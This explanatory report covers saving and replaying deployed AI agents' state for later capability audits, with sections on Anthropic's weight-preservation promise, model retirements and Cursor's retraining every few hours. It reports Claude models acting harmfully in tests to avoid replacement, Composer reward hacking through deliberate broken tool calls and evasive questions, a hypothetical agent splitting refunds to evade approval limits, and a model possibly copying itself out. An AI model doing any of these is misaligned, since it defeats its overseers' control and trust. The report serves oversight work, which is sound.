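# Saving and replaying the state of deployed AI agents for later capability tests

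## What makes up a deployed agent's state, and what it means to restore it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, such as running a command or looking up an order, and reading the result. Companies test agents before release to learn what they can do, including things the companies would rather they could not do. Until recently, such a test stayed useful for months, because a developer trained a model, froze its weights (the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output), tested it, and shipped it unchanged.

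Many agents now change while people use them. They write notes and read them again weeks later. Developers rewrite their instructions and add tools, and some retrain the weights of a product already on sale. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, sorts these changes by whether the new information is kept in the current conversation and lost when the session ends, saved in an external store that later sessions read, or trained into the weights. Copies of one released product become different because each meets different users and tasks, and Pacchiardi and colleagues think it is infeasible to test every copy after every change.

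An adapted instance is a deployed agent at a given moment, including everything it has gained since release. Saving its state means keeping enough of it to rebuild the agent later and run new tests on it.

### Why a release test goes out of date

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's essay *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses the example of an invented coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights shift a little each time a user accepts or corrects a suggestion. At release, testers find that it gives only limited help with exploiting known software flaws. Security researchers then spend six months discussing such flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting them, so the testers' report no longer describes the current model. The essay does not extend this concern to memory, because anyone can delete a harmful document,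 while nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. This distinction matters for repair but is less useful for testing, because an agent with frozen weights can still gain a good deal of capability from its notes.

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) measured how much memory improved an agent's success rate. The agent handled 97 simulated bank customers' requests, four times each, starting with an empty memory. When it learned only whether it had succeeded and then wrote itself a rule, its success rate rose to 1.6 times that of an agent without memory. When it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, the rate rose to 2.6 times, and it solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the agent without memory never solved. The authors work for the company that makes the memory system, and because the requests were repeated, part of the gain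 comes from recalling earlier answers. That recall still counts for a tester who wants to know whether a particular agent could do a particular task on a given date.

Gains in real products look smaller. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) reports that task completion on the AppWorld benchmark rose from about 88 to about 93 percent after IBM's engineers added memory to CUGA, the company's multi-agent assistant. An earlier trial had found no significant effect because a bug kept the agent from adding anything to its initial notes. A tester would have needed to know what the memory contained, not only that the product had one.

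An agent can also lose ability as it changes. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), six models rewrote expert-written skill documents, which are instructions that an agent loads when a task calls for them, thirty times without feedback. The average pass rate on the SkillsBench tasks fell by 7.1 points after one rewrite and by 14.6 after thirty. Across all the benchmarks, only 23 percent of the items that the models would not have written themselves survived, compared with 84 percent of the items that they reliably produced unaided. Restoring the lost expert items recovered most of the lost pass rate on SkillsBench. An agent may therefore have been more capable six months ago than a test of it today would show.

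### A support agent in March and September

Suppose a retailer launches a customer-support agent on 1 March. The retailer rents the language model from a large developer and has tuned it on old tickets. Such tuning is common. For example, in *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) trained more than 200 versions of thirteen open models on support tasks at the business-phone company Dialpad. The agent also keeps notes on how it settled past disputes, and by September it has six months of them.

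In September, an auditor notices that the agent has split one large refund into several small credits, each below the sum that needs a manager's approval. If it could already do this in March, the release test missed something and the retailer has six months of refunds to check. If the behavior came from a note the agent wrote in July or a tool the retailer added in August, the release test may have been sound, the search is much shorter, and the retailer knows what to remove. Testing the September agent cannot distinguish these cases, so the auditor needs the agent as it was in March.

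### The parts of the state

Researchers have written an agent's state as a list of parts before. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, use four (model-side state, memory, tools and skills, and the workflow that routes work between them) and keep the outside environment separate. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, list the user's goal, the conversation, memory, tools and the environment, and treat the weights and the random-number generator as conditions on each call to the model. Somebody who means to rebuild an agent has to save all of these and has to know whom to ask for each, so a longer list is handier:

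$$Z_t = (W_t, A_t, M_t, P_t, C_t, B_t, E_t, V_t)$$

The subscript $t$ is the date. In the retailer's case the question is about $Z_{\text{March}}$, and the auditor has only $Z_{\text{September}}$.

| Symbol | Part | In the support agent | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $W$ | Base weights | The rented language model | Model developer |
| $A$ | Adapter | A small file trained on old tickets | Application builder, or the developer if it hosts the tuning |
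| $M$ | Memory store | Six months of notes on disputes | Application builder, the user, or a memory vendor |
| $P$ | Prompts | Refund policy, tone, descriptions of the tools | Application builder |
| $C$ | Scaffold | Code that builds prompts and calls the refund tool | Application builder |
| $B$ | Sandbox | Working files and running processes | Application builder, a cloud host, or the user |
| $E$ | Outside services | Order database, payment system, clock | Third parties and other departments |
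| $V$ | Serving settings | Software version, hardware, numerical precision, sampling seed | Model developer or cloud host |

An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that changes a model's behaviour while the base weights stay fixed. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For a $d \times k$ weight matrix $X$, LoRA adds a product $LR$, where $L$ is $d \times r$ and $R$ is $r \times k$. This takes $r(d+k)$ new parameters, far fewer than the $dk$ in $X$ when $r$ is small. *MinT* (2026), which describes a system for training and serving many adapters, reports that an adapter with $r = 32$ for a four-billion-parameter model took up about 252 MiB, or about 3.3 percent of the size of the base weights. The retailer could store a copy from every week of the year very cheaply. But each copy is useless without the exact base model it was trained on, which in the retailer's case is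 stored on somebody else's computers.

The memory store is the text or records the agent writes in one session and reads in later ones. It is also usually small, and it can change from minute to minute. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, point out that a passing remark, once stored, may come back later as established knowledge, so one conversation in April can still affect the agent in September. Saving successive versions of a store is not hard. *Springdrift* (2026), a runtime for long-lived agents, keeps the agent's configuration, memory and logs in git, the version-control tool programmers use for code, and can restore all of them to any past commit with one command. This recovers $M$ and much of $P$, but not a hosted model's weights.

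The scaffold (many authors call it the harness) is the code around the model that builds its prompts, calls tools and feeds back results. If an agent is saved partway through a conversation, its state also includes that conversation, which the scaffold holds. Scaffolds can matter as much as models. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger and became the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. The paper concludes that when the added system makes a model considerably more capable, the company that built the system is best placed to take at least some of the responsibility for the risk. That company is often also the only one with a copy of the code as it stood in March.

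The sandbox is the isolated computer environment in which an agent runs commands and keeps files, and everything inside it can be saved in one copy. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates this local state from the remote state of outside services, which belongs to the service's owner and which the agent can see and change only through the service's interface. A copy of the retailer's sandbox therefore does not include the order database, and a report restored from March may not match the current orders. To reverse remote changes, Planarian records an undo step for each supported database change and applies the steps in reverse order. It rejects operations that it cannot undo and assumes that nobody else is altering the same records. This suits an agent undoing a recent mistake, but a retailer cannot reverse six months of live payments for an audit, so the test will need a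 simulated payment system.

Such lists can easily omit permissions, credentials and open commitments, which *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts as part of an agent's lasting state. The approval limit in the refund example is a permission. If the retailer raised it in June, an agent restored from March but tested under the June limit has a different reason to split refunds, or none. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works on persistent agents and found far more on storing and retrieving state than on recovering it.

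Serving settings are the part of an agent's state that an application builder is least likely to see. Even the model's name may be misleading, since a provider can change what it refers to. The logging software in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) therefore records both the model name a researcher requested and the name the provider reported.

All eight parts have to come from the same moment. March's adapter with May's notes makes an agent that never existed.

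### Restoring an instance and replaying an episode

Restoring an instance means rebuilding $Z_t$ from saved state so that a tester can give it new tasks. Replaying an episode means running a recorded conversation or job again, with the same model or another one. The exact text that went into a model call is enough to replay that call, because the scaffold had already picked the relevant notes. A restored agent will face requests it never saw in March and look up other notes, so the tester needs the whole store of notes.

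Replaying and restoring an agent are also useful for different questions. If no customer in March asked for a refund above the approval limit, the auditor could replay every ticket from that month and never see the agent split a refund, although it might have done so if a customer had asked for a larger one. To find out, the auditor would have to restore the March agent and give it a large refund to handle. A replay is better for working out why the agent acted as it did on a particular day.

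*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), a protocol for repeating the runs of agents that use tools, distinguishes live reruns from controlled replays. In a live rerun, the agent calls its tools again, so any difference from the original run may come from the agent or from tools that now respond differently. A controlled replay supplies a frozen environment instead. Recorded responses from the original run are not enough, because the agent may make a tool call that it did not make the first time, and the tester needs a rule for that case.

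Testing a restored agent can also change it if the agent keeps taking notes during the test. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) avoids this by testing copies. The researchers stopped at six points in an agent's learning, copied its stored memories or skills, and tested the copy on tasks the agent had not learned from. This is restoring in the sense used here, and it worked because they made the copies during learning.

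A tester who has two complete states can swap parts between them. The auditor could give the March agent September's notes and see whether it starts splitting refunds. Some evidence suggests that ability does transfer with notes. When Tablan and colleagues let Mistral Large read the store that Claude Sonnet 5 had built, Mistral's success rate rose 22 points above its result without memory. Claude gained about 7 points from reading Mistral's store, so the same notes may not help another model equally. A tester can also isolate the effect of the code. One of the two test modes in *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) keeps the model and its prompting fixed, carries no memory forward, and changes only the tools and other capabilities on offer, so any drop in performance must come from those changes.

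### Three grades of fidelity

How closely must the rebuilt agent match the original? Let $p(y \mid Z, x)$ be the probability that an agent in state $Z$ gives output $y$ to input $x$, and let $\hat{Z}$ be the rebuilt state.

A restoration is bitwise identical if it always gives the same output as the original for the same input, to the last bit. Hydari and Iqbal show by induction when this happens. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If two copies have the same weights, the same text so far and the same random-number generator state, and the arithmetic is the same, both compute the same probabilities, draw the same number and pick the same token. Their text and generator states then still match, so the argument repeats for the next token. In practice, the arithmetic tends to differ, since a busy server may compute slightly different scores for the same request at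 different times. Even when the probabilities are the same, different random draws can change what the agent does. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy support agent, the next step is to look up the order with probability 0.64, to escalate with 0.20, to ask for clarification with 0.14 and to deny the request with 0.02, so more than a third of fresh runs do something other than look up the order.

Bitwise identity lets testers check a single event, such as whether this model, given this text, produced this refund. It also lets them isolate causes. If they delete the July note and rerun the episode with everything else equal, any difference comes from the deletion. Bitwise identity gives little information about how often the agent would behave that way.

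For most questions about capability, the rebuilt agent has to be equal in distribution to the original, with $p(y \mid \hat{Z}, x) = p(y \mid Z, x)$ on the inputs that matter. Single runs can differ, but the rates of success and failure match, so testing takes repeated runs. If the March agent would have split a large refund one time in ten, 29 independent attempts are needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Estimating a rate near one half to within five percentage points takes about 385. The match is hard to check because the original is gone, and the only basis for comparison is whatever success rates somebody measured and recorded in March. Without such figures, a claim of equal distribution rests on the argument that every part is the same.

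The remaining grade is approximate restoration, in which the tester replaces some of the parts with stand-ins. It can show whether an agent built like this one could have done the task at all, but how useful the result is depends on which part the tester replaced. A simulated order database that returns sensible orders probably changes little. Replacing the March model with a newer one may matter a great deal, because if the newer model splits the refund, it may simply be more capable. Failure is also weak evidence, because the missing part may have supplied the ability.

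The auditor could still answer the question using a simulated payment system. That would take the March versions of the weights, adapter, notes, prompts and code, and a few dozen large refunds to try. The retailer can keep the adapter, notes, prompts and code itself, but the model's developer decides whether to keep the weights until September.

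## Anthropic's promise to keep the weights of retired models

Suppose the retailer's support agent ran in March 2026 on Claude Opus 4.1, a model rented from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic retired the model on 5 August, and requests to retired models fail, according to *Model deprecations*, the company's list of retirement dates. An auditor who wanted to test the agent again in September would therefore depend on Anthropic still having the weights and agreeing to run them. Anthropic has publicly promised to keep the weights, but not to run them.

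### The terms of the promise

On 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of all models that it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. As worded, the promise covers Claude 1, which Anthropic had retired a year earlier, but the company did not confirm that it still had every old file. It also did not define "significant" internal use, which matters because a dangerous model may never be released to customers. OpenAI, for example, attributes the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to an internal-only research model.

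Anthropic gave four reasons for the promise. Some users prefer an old model even when newer ones are more capable, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid replacement when testers left them no other way to object, and Anthropic hopes that a milder form of retirement will reduce this risk. Models might also have morally relevant preferences or experiences, which Anthropic called the most speculative reason. It did not mention looking for dangerous abilities that testers had missed at release, though the research reason is similar.

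Anthropic described keeping the weights as a "small and low-cost" step. It also promised to keep a report on each model it retires, containing the company's analysis of the deployment and interviews with the model about its development and use. Anthropic did not say whether these reports include test scores, which a later tester would need more than the interviews.

### Claude Opus 3 and the models retired after it

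Claude Opus 3, released in March 2024, was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026. On 25 February, Anthropic announced in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that paying users of its chat site would keep access. It also offered the model on request through its API (the interface other companies' software uses to call a model) and said it would grant such requests liberally.

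Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because many users and researchers were fond of it, and made no similar commitment for other models. By the end of November it had retired seven more, most recently Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. Outside researchers can therefore still test Opus 3, which dates from March 2024, but they can no longer test Sonnet 4.5 through Anthropic's own service, although customers were using it a week ago. Amazon sets its own retirement dates for Claude models on Bedrock, as Google does for the version of Claude it manages, so a model may be retired later or sooner there. Anthropic hopes to make past models public again but has given no date.

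The Opus 3 case is weak evidence that the archive works. Anthropic kept the model running, so nobody had to load its weights from storage years later on newer hardware and software. Companies that depend on backups usually practise restoring them, but Anthropic has not promised to do so.

### Why storing a model is cheap and serving it is not

The cost of storing a model's weights depends on their size. Anthropic does not publish the sizes of its models, but an outside estimate in *GPT-4* (Thompson, 2023) puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at 1.76 trillion parameters, or 3.52 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. If storage costs two cents per gigabyte per month, keeping one copy costs about $70 a month. A company that changes its weights every few hours, as the coding-tool maker Cursor does, would pay more to keep every version.

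For the model to answer requests, the same weights must be loaded into the memory of specialized chips. If each chip has 192 gigabytes, the model needs at least 19 of them. Even if nobody sends a request, at $3 per chip per hour they cost about $500,000 a year, nearly 600 times the cost of storing one copy. These prices are round assumptions, but the gap is so wide that even large errors in them would not close it.

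Anthropic explains its retirements by saying that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in line with the number of models. A simple sum shows why this is plausible. Let $U$ be the cost of the computing that all users' requests take, and let $F$ be the cost of keeping one model ready, which includes its chips, spare capacity for busy hours and the engineers who maintain its code. Serving $K$ models then costs

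$$U + KF.$$

If the users of an old model move to a new one, $U$ hardly changes and the company saves $F$. But a tester needs the old model only for the length of the test. At the prices above, 19 chips for a week cost about $9,600, and paying someone to get the old code running may well cost more than that. Serving costs can justify closing public access to an old model, but they are a poor reason to refuse an auditor a week with it.

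Keeping the weights also creates a security risk. In *On model weight preservation*, Häggström imagines that Anthropic discovers, some time after releasing a model, that it is extremely capable at something like building biological weapons. If the company keeps the weights, an outsider could steal them, or the model could copy itself out of the company's systems. Häggström concludes that Anthropic should then break its promise, and that it should not have made a promise it may have to break.

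This objection is a problem for reassessment, because a dangerous model is the one whose earlier tests most need checking. A reader replied to Häggström that the company could hold such weights offline in a high-security facility, let safety researchers study them for a time, and then delete them. That seems better than immediate deletion, since weights on an offline disk are harder to steal than weights on thousands of connected servers. But Anthropic's promise, as worded, has no exception for dangerous models and lasts as long as the company exists.

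### What a tester needs besides the weights

The promise covers only $W$, the base weights, out of the eight parts of an agent's state. Running the weights also requires at least a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and gives each one the number it had in training, and inference code, which performs the model's calculations and picks each next token. Anthropic mentioned neither, but it probably intends to keep both, because it said it wants to be able to make past models available again.

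Anthropic also did not mention system prompts or safety filters, and this omission matters more. A system prompt is the text that a company puts in front of every conversation in its own app. The retailer, which calls the model through the API, writes its own. Safety filters are separate programs, often models themselves, that block or redirect some requests. For example, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report on the campaign to save OpenAI's GPT-4o, ChatGPT users who had selected that model noticed in September 2025 that a different one was answering them on emotional or sensitive subjects. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained this as a safety measure. A tester with only GPT-4o's weights would get answers that those users never saw.

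A tester who wants to know the worst a model could do may prefer to run it without filters, but finding out what customers could get from the product in March requires March's filters as well as the weights.

Anthropic did not say whether it will keep machines that can run the weights. A company can usually move weights to a different kind of chip, but the arithmetic then changes slightly. Anthropic also did not say which copy of the weights it keeps. A company may have served a compressed copy, with fewer bits per parameter, while archiving the full one. The settings available to outside testers can change even while a model is still on sale. In the API version dated 21 October 2026, Anthropic removed the temperature setting, which controls how random the choice of each token is. A tester who wants to repeat an older model's test at a particular temperature has to use an earlier version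 of the API.

Anthropic said nothing about intermediate checkpoints, the copies that developers save during training, which could show when an ability first appeared. It also did not say whether each update to a released model counts as a separate model. This matters for short-lived updates. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the new version praised whatever users said and went along with plainly dangerous decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Someone investigating a conversation from those days would need the withdrawn weights, since the versions from before and after would be poor substitutes.

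On a plain reading, the promise also leaves out customers' fine-tuned versions and adapters, because a version trained for one customer's own use is not publicly released. A retailer that kept its own adapter would still need Anthropic to load it onto the archived base weights. If the provider ran the tuning and never handed over the file, the retailer would have no adapter to load.

Outsiders have to take Anthropic's word even about the weights. The company did not offer auditors the right to have a stored model run for them, or any way to check that the files exist. It also did not say who would take over the weights if it closed.

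### What other developers have published

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. A year later, the retirement policies of OpenAI and Google still do not include such a promise.

| Developer | Promise to keep weights | Notice before retirement | After retirement |
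|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, for the company's lifetime | At least 60 days | Requests fail; Opus 3 is an exception |
| OpenAI, hosted models | None in its retirement policy | At least 6 months; 3 for specialized versions; as little as 2 weeks for previews | Standard API refuses requests; some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity |
| Google, Gemini models | None in its retirement policy | Gives a date for each version; blocks new access a month before | Requests fail on Google Cloud; the Gemini API may answer with a newer model |
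| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Anyone can keep a copy | Each host sets its own date | Anyone with a copy can run it |

OpenAI gives customers much longer notice than Anthropic, and its offer of dedicated capacity could let a customer keep testing an old model by paying for the chips. But fine-tuned versions of a model shut down with it. A Google Cloud document from May 2026 describes retired models as "permanently deactivated", which means that customers cannot reach them, but not necessarily that Google has deleted the files.

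*Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, asks whether the company puts retired weights in cold storage or deletes them. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group called on OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's March 2025 weights, or at least to promise publicly not to delete them. OpenAI had not responded by 11 October, according to 量子位. The company may well keep everything, since storage costs so little, but a customer planning an audit cannot count on it.

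OpenAI has also released models whose weights anyone can download. When it published gpt-oss in August 2025, it withheld the architecture and training methods of its most advanced models, as Fortune (2025) noted, but users could keep copies of the gpt-oss weights without relying on a promise from OpenAI. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* listed both sizes of gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 for removal on 1 May 2026. Customers could move gpt-oss to their own machines and keep it indefinitely, but users of Opus 4 had to find another host, and Anthropic's own service dropped the model six weeks later. A customer who downloads the weights still has to save the prompts, inference code and settings.

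### What a model's name guarantees

Developers often put a date in a model's name so that customers can tell versions apart. For example, OpenAI sells gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and gpt-4o-2024-11-20, and readers of a test report that mentions only "GPT-4o" can't tell which one the testers used. A dated name identifies the version, but the server software, chips and filters around it can still change, and the developer can still withdraw it. OpenAI will shut down both of these GPT-4o versions on 14 January 2027.

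A published minimum lifetime does not always hold either. iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally* reported that Anthropic withdrew its newest models worldwide in June 2026 after a US export control order. The government did not lift the restrictions until weeks later, so a tester in the middle of a comparison would have had to wait.

Some names never referred to one fixed version. Anthropic's model names have carried no date since Claude Opus 4.6, and the company does not state in its list of retirements whether the weights behind such a name stay the same. According to oaoage's *AI モデルの廃止・停止日の一覧（OpenAI・Claude・Gemini）*, a Japanese list of retirement dates, Google planned to answer calls to gemini-2.5-flash on its Gemini API with gemini-3.5-flash-lite from 1 December 2026, and to charge the newer model's price. That keeps customers' software working, but an error message would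 be safer, because a tester who missed the notice would record the newer model's results under the old one's name.

OpenAI's model name chat-latest refers to whichever model ChatGPT is using at the time. In its *Changelog* for 24 November 2026, OpenAI told developers that it would regularly update the version behind the name. A tester who recorded only "chat-latest" would have to work out from the test date which weights had produced the answers.

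## Cursor's coding model, retrained every few hours

Anthropic's promise to keep the weights of released models suits a company that doesn't change its models after release. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, retrained its own coding model, Composer, on users' reactions and shipped new weights as often as every five hours. Users who chose the Auto setting, which lets Cursor pick the model, could get a different version in the afternoon than in the morning. To test what Composer could do on one afternoon in March, an auditor would need to know which checkpoint (saved copy of the weights) was live at that hour, and Cursor would need to have kept it.

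### From a user's reaction to new weights

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor describe the retraining cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries things, a program gives each attempt a numerical score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers usually train coding models this way in simulated projects. Jackson and colleagues argue that it is much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer, so they based the rewards on real customers' use of the model.

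Cursor's editor records how users respond to Composer's work. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current checkpoint, converts the responses into rewards, and uses those rewards to update all the model's weights. It then runs its test suites on the new checkpoint and deploys it if nothing has become significantly worse. Each round takes about five hours, and the next round uses responses to the new version.

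Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give some users one version and others another. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before answers fell by 10.3 percent. Jackson and colleagues do not report the number of participants, the length of the tests or the margins of error. They also do not say how many rounds of retraining produced the gains, so the figures don't show how much one checkpoint differs from the next.

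### Why every version goes to customers

Cursor first used the method on Tab, a smaller-scale feature that predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. Suppose Tab should show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25 percent chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

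$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.25. A model that maximizes this reward learns when to keep quiet.

To improve the model, the training program needs to know in which direction to move the weights. Let $\theta$ be the weights, $s$ the state of the user's code, $a$ a suggestion, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ the probability that the model makes that suggestion, $R(s,a)$ the reward and $J(\theta)$ the average reward. The policy gradient theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning, gives the direction as

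$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right].$$

The average on the right is over suggestions made by the model with weights $\theta$. Each update changes the weights, so the old suggestions no longer come from the model being trained. Cursor therefore has to deploy the new model to users to collect the next batch. For Tab, which handled more than 400 million requests a day, deploying a checkpoint and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours, enough for 12 to 16 rounds a day.

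Cursor's method turns each intermediate checkpoint that passes the tests into a product, whereas ordinary training produces many intermediate checkpoints that no customer uses. Somebody may therefore later need to know what one of Cursor's intermediate checkpoints could do.

The Tab model from this process made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$) and had to dismiss far fewer bad ones.

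### What a checkpoint has to pass

Jackson and colleagues name only one test suite, CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the tasks come with short, vague instructions and need large changes, with a median of 181 changed lines compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public benchmarks. Cursor has also described tests of how well Composer handles ambiguous requests and interruptions, follows instructions, writes clean code, and refrains from editing when a user only asked a question.

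These tests are meant to catch versions of Composer that have become worse coding assistants, so a checkpoint that had become better at breaking into other people's software could pass all of them.

Small losses could also go undetected if Cursor compares each checkpoint only with the one before it, which Jackson and colleagues neither confirm nor rule out. A drop of 0.01 points on CursorBench would be far too small to notice in one round, but at one round every five hours, a year of such drops would lower the score by more than 17 points. Also comparing each checkpoint with a fixed older one would catch this, but only if Cursor had kept the older checkpoint or its scores.

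### Habits that Composer picked up and lost

Jackson and colleagues report two cases of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage. In one, Cursor originally threw away examples in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make a deliberately broken call when it was likely to fail at a task, because this avoided a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

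In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question, since the reward did not penalize it for code it had not written. The share of responses containing edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

Both habits came from training on live users, so some customers probably worked with a Composer that had them. Cursor has not published the dates. A customer would need a checkpoint from before the fix to tell whether the first habit caused a strange session in that period.

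### Whether Cursor still retrains at this pace

Nobody outside the company can tell whether either cycle is still running. Composer 2 replaced Composer 1.5 in March 2026, and Composer 2.5 followed later. *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes training in simulated projects, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Cursor trained Composer 2.5 the same way, with some changes. Neither shows whether live retraining continued on the newer models.

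SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, and the announcement (Cursor, 2026) does not mention retraining on users' responses. Composer 2.5 was still in use on 5 November, when outages.live's *Cursor* (2026) listed a fault affecting it. On 30 November the editor became Grok Build but kept Cursor's scaffold, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026). Cursor has retrained its model as often as every five hours, but Grok Build may or may not do so today.

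### Which checkpoint answered a particular user

Jackson and colleagues say that the training data comes entirely or almost entirely from the model being trained. To ensure that, Cursor must at least be able to separate responses to the current checkpoint from responses to earlier ones while it is collecting them. When it trained Composer 2, it stored groups of practice sessions with a label for the version of the weights that had produced them. Cursor can therefore label sessions this way, but it has not said that it does so for customers or that customers can see the label. Jackson and colleagues also do not say which checkpoints Cursor keeps or for how long.

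The session's date alone would not identify the model version. With a new checkpoint every five hours, about five versions are live each day, and an A/B test puts two in use at once. The session may not have used Composer at all, since the renamed tool also offers models from Anthropic, Google and others. AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reports that access to OpenAI's models is temporary, with no end date announced.

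Recording which model version handled each request would cost almost nothing. An eight-byte label on each of Tab's 400 million daily requests comes to 3.2 gigabytes a day, or about 1.2 terabytes a year. At two cents per gigabyte per month, the price assumed for GPT-4's weights above, storing a full year of labels costs about $23 a month. Without the labels, an archive of checkpoints is much less useful, because an investigator would have to guess which one to load.

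### The cost of keeping every checkpoint

Cursor built Composer 2 and 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, a model with 1.04 trillion parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot AI lets anyone download. Testing only the base model would underestimate what Cursor's customers had, since Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 on CursorBench and Composer 2 scored 61.3. Cursor changed all the weights, so an exact copy of a checkpoint has to include all of them.

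At one byte per parameter, a full copy takes 1.04 terabytes. A year has 8,760 hours, so a checkpoint every five hours makes 1,752 a year, and

$$1{,}752 \times 1.04\ \text{TB} \approx 1{,}822\ \text{TB}.$$

At two cents per gigabyte per month, storing the year's archive costs about $36,400 a month once it is complete, or $437,000 for each further year. That is about the cost of running 17 chips day and night at the $3 an hour assumed earlier. Cursor, which SpaceX had the right to buy for $60 billion, could afford it but would have to decide that the archive was worth the money.

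Storing only the differences between checkpoints takes far less space than storing each checkpoint in full, because most stored weights do not change from one training step to the next. Developers often store weights in a 16-bit format that keeps only about two or three significant decimal digits, and most updates are too small to change the rounded value. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured six open models and found that only 0.6 to 1.2 percent of the values changed in a training step. It also cites a case in which the average difference was 1.98 percent of a full checkpoint.

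Cursor reports even smaller files for Composer 2, where the difference from each training step compressed to "a handful of gigabytes". Baseten, which hosts models for other companies, reduced 717 GiB of data for the model GLM-5.3 to 1.55 GiB in an example where only about 0.09 percent of the values had changed.

The method has to reproduce the new weights exactly. Subtracting the old value from the new one and later adding the difference back can give a slightly different number because of rounding. Jiang and colleagues instead record which stored bits differ between the two values, and flipping those bits in the old value gives the new one exactly.

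The table shows what each choice would cost for a year of checkpoints taken every five hours. The rows with differences or adapters include one full copy of the starting model, and the row with weekly full copies includes 52 full copies.

| What the company keeps | Size of each | Total after a year | Monthly cost after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copies, two bytes per parameter | 2.08 TB | 3,644 TB | $72,900 |
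| Full copies, one byte per parameter | 1.04 TB | 1,822 TB | $36,400 |
| Differences of 1.98 percent, plus a full copy every week | 20.6 GB | 90 TB | $1,800 |
| Differences of 1.98 percent | 20.6 GB | 37 TB | $740 |
| Adapters of 7.69 billion values | 15.4 GB | 28 TB | $560 |
| Differences of 5 GB | 5 GB | 10 TB | $200 |

The rows for differences are based on one training step between shipped checkpoints. Cursor has not said how many steps it runs per round. Ten steps could change up to ten times as many values, which would raise the cost in the 1.98 percent row to about $7,200 a month, still a fifth of the cost of full copies.

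Each difference can be applied only to the checkpoint it was computed from. To rebuild the last checkpoint of the year from the first, a program would have to apply 1,751 differences in order, and one lost or damaged file would make every later checkpoint unrecoverable. Fireworks, which ran the model during Composer 2's training, has customers start with a full copy and attach checksums to the differences. A checksum can detect a damaged file but not repair it. Saving a full copy each week limits the loss to a week of checkpoints and the chain to 34 differences.

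Part of such an archive may already exist. During Composer 2's training, Cursor uploaded the differences to a cloud storage bucket, and the computers running the model downloaded them and rebuilt the weights. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* describes the same arrangement for TRL, an open-source training library. A team that works this way could build an archive by keeping these files and the starting copy of the weights.

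A complete series of checkpoints would let a tester find the training round in which an ability appeared, which two checkpoints would not. Suppose Composer can exploit a certain software flaw in September but could not in March. About 876 checkpoints lie in between. The tester tries the middle one, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on, and finds the five-hour round after about ten tests. The tester could then look for the cause in that round's data. The search works only if the ability stayed once it appeared, so it could miss a habit like the broken tool calls, which came and went.

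### Adapters as a cheaper route

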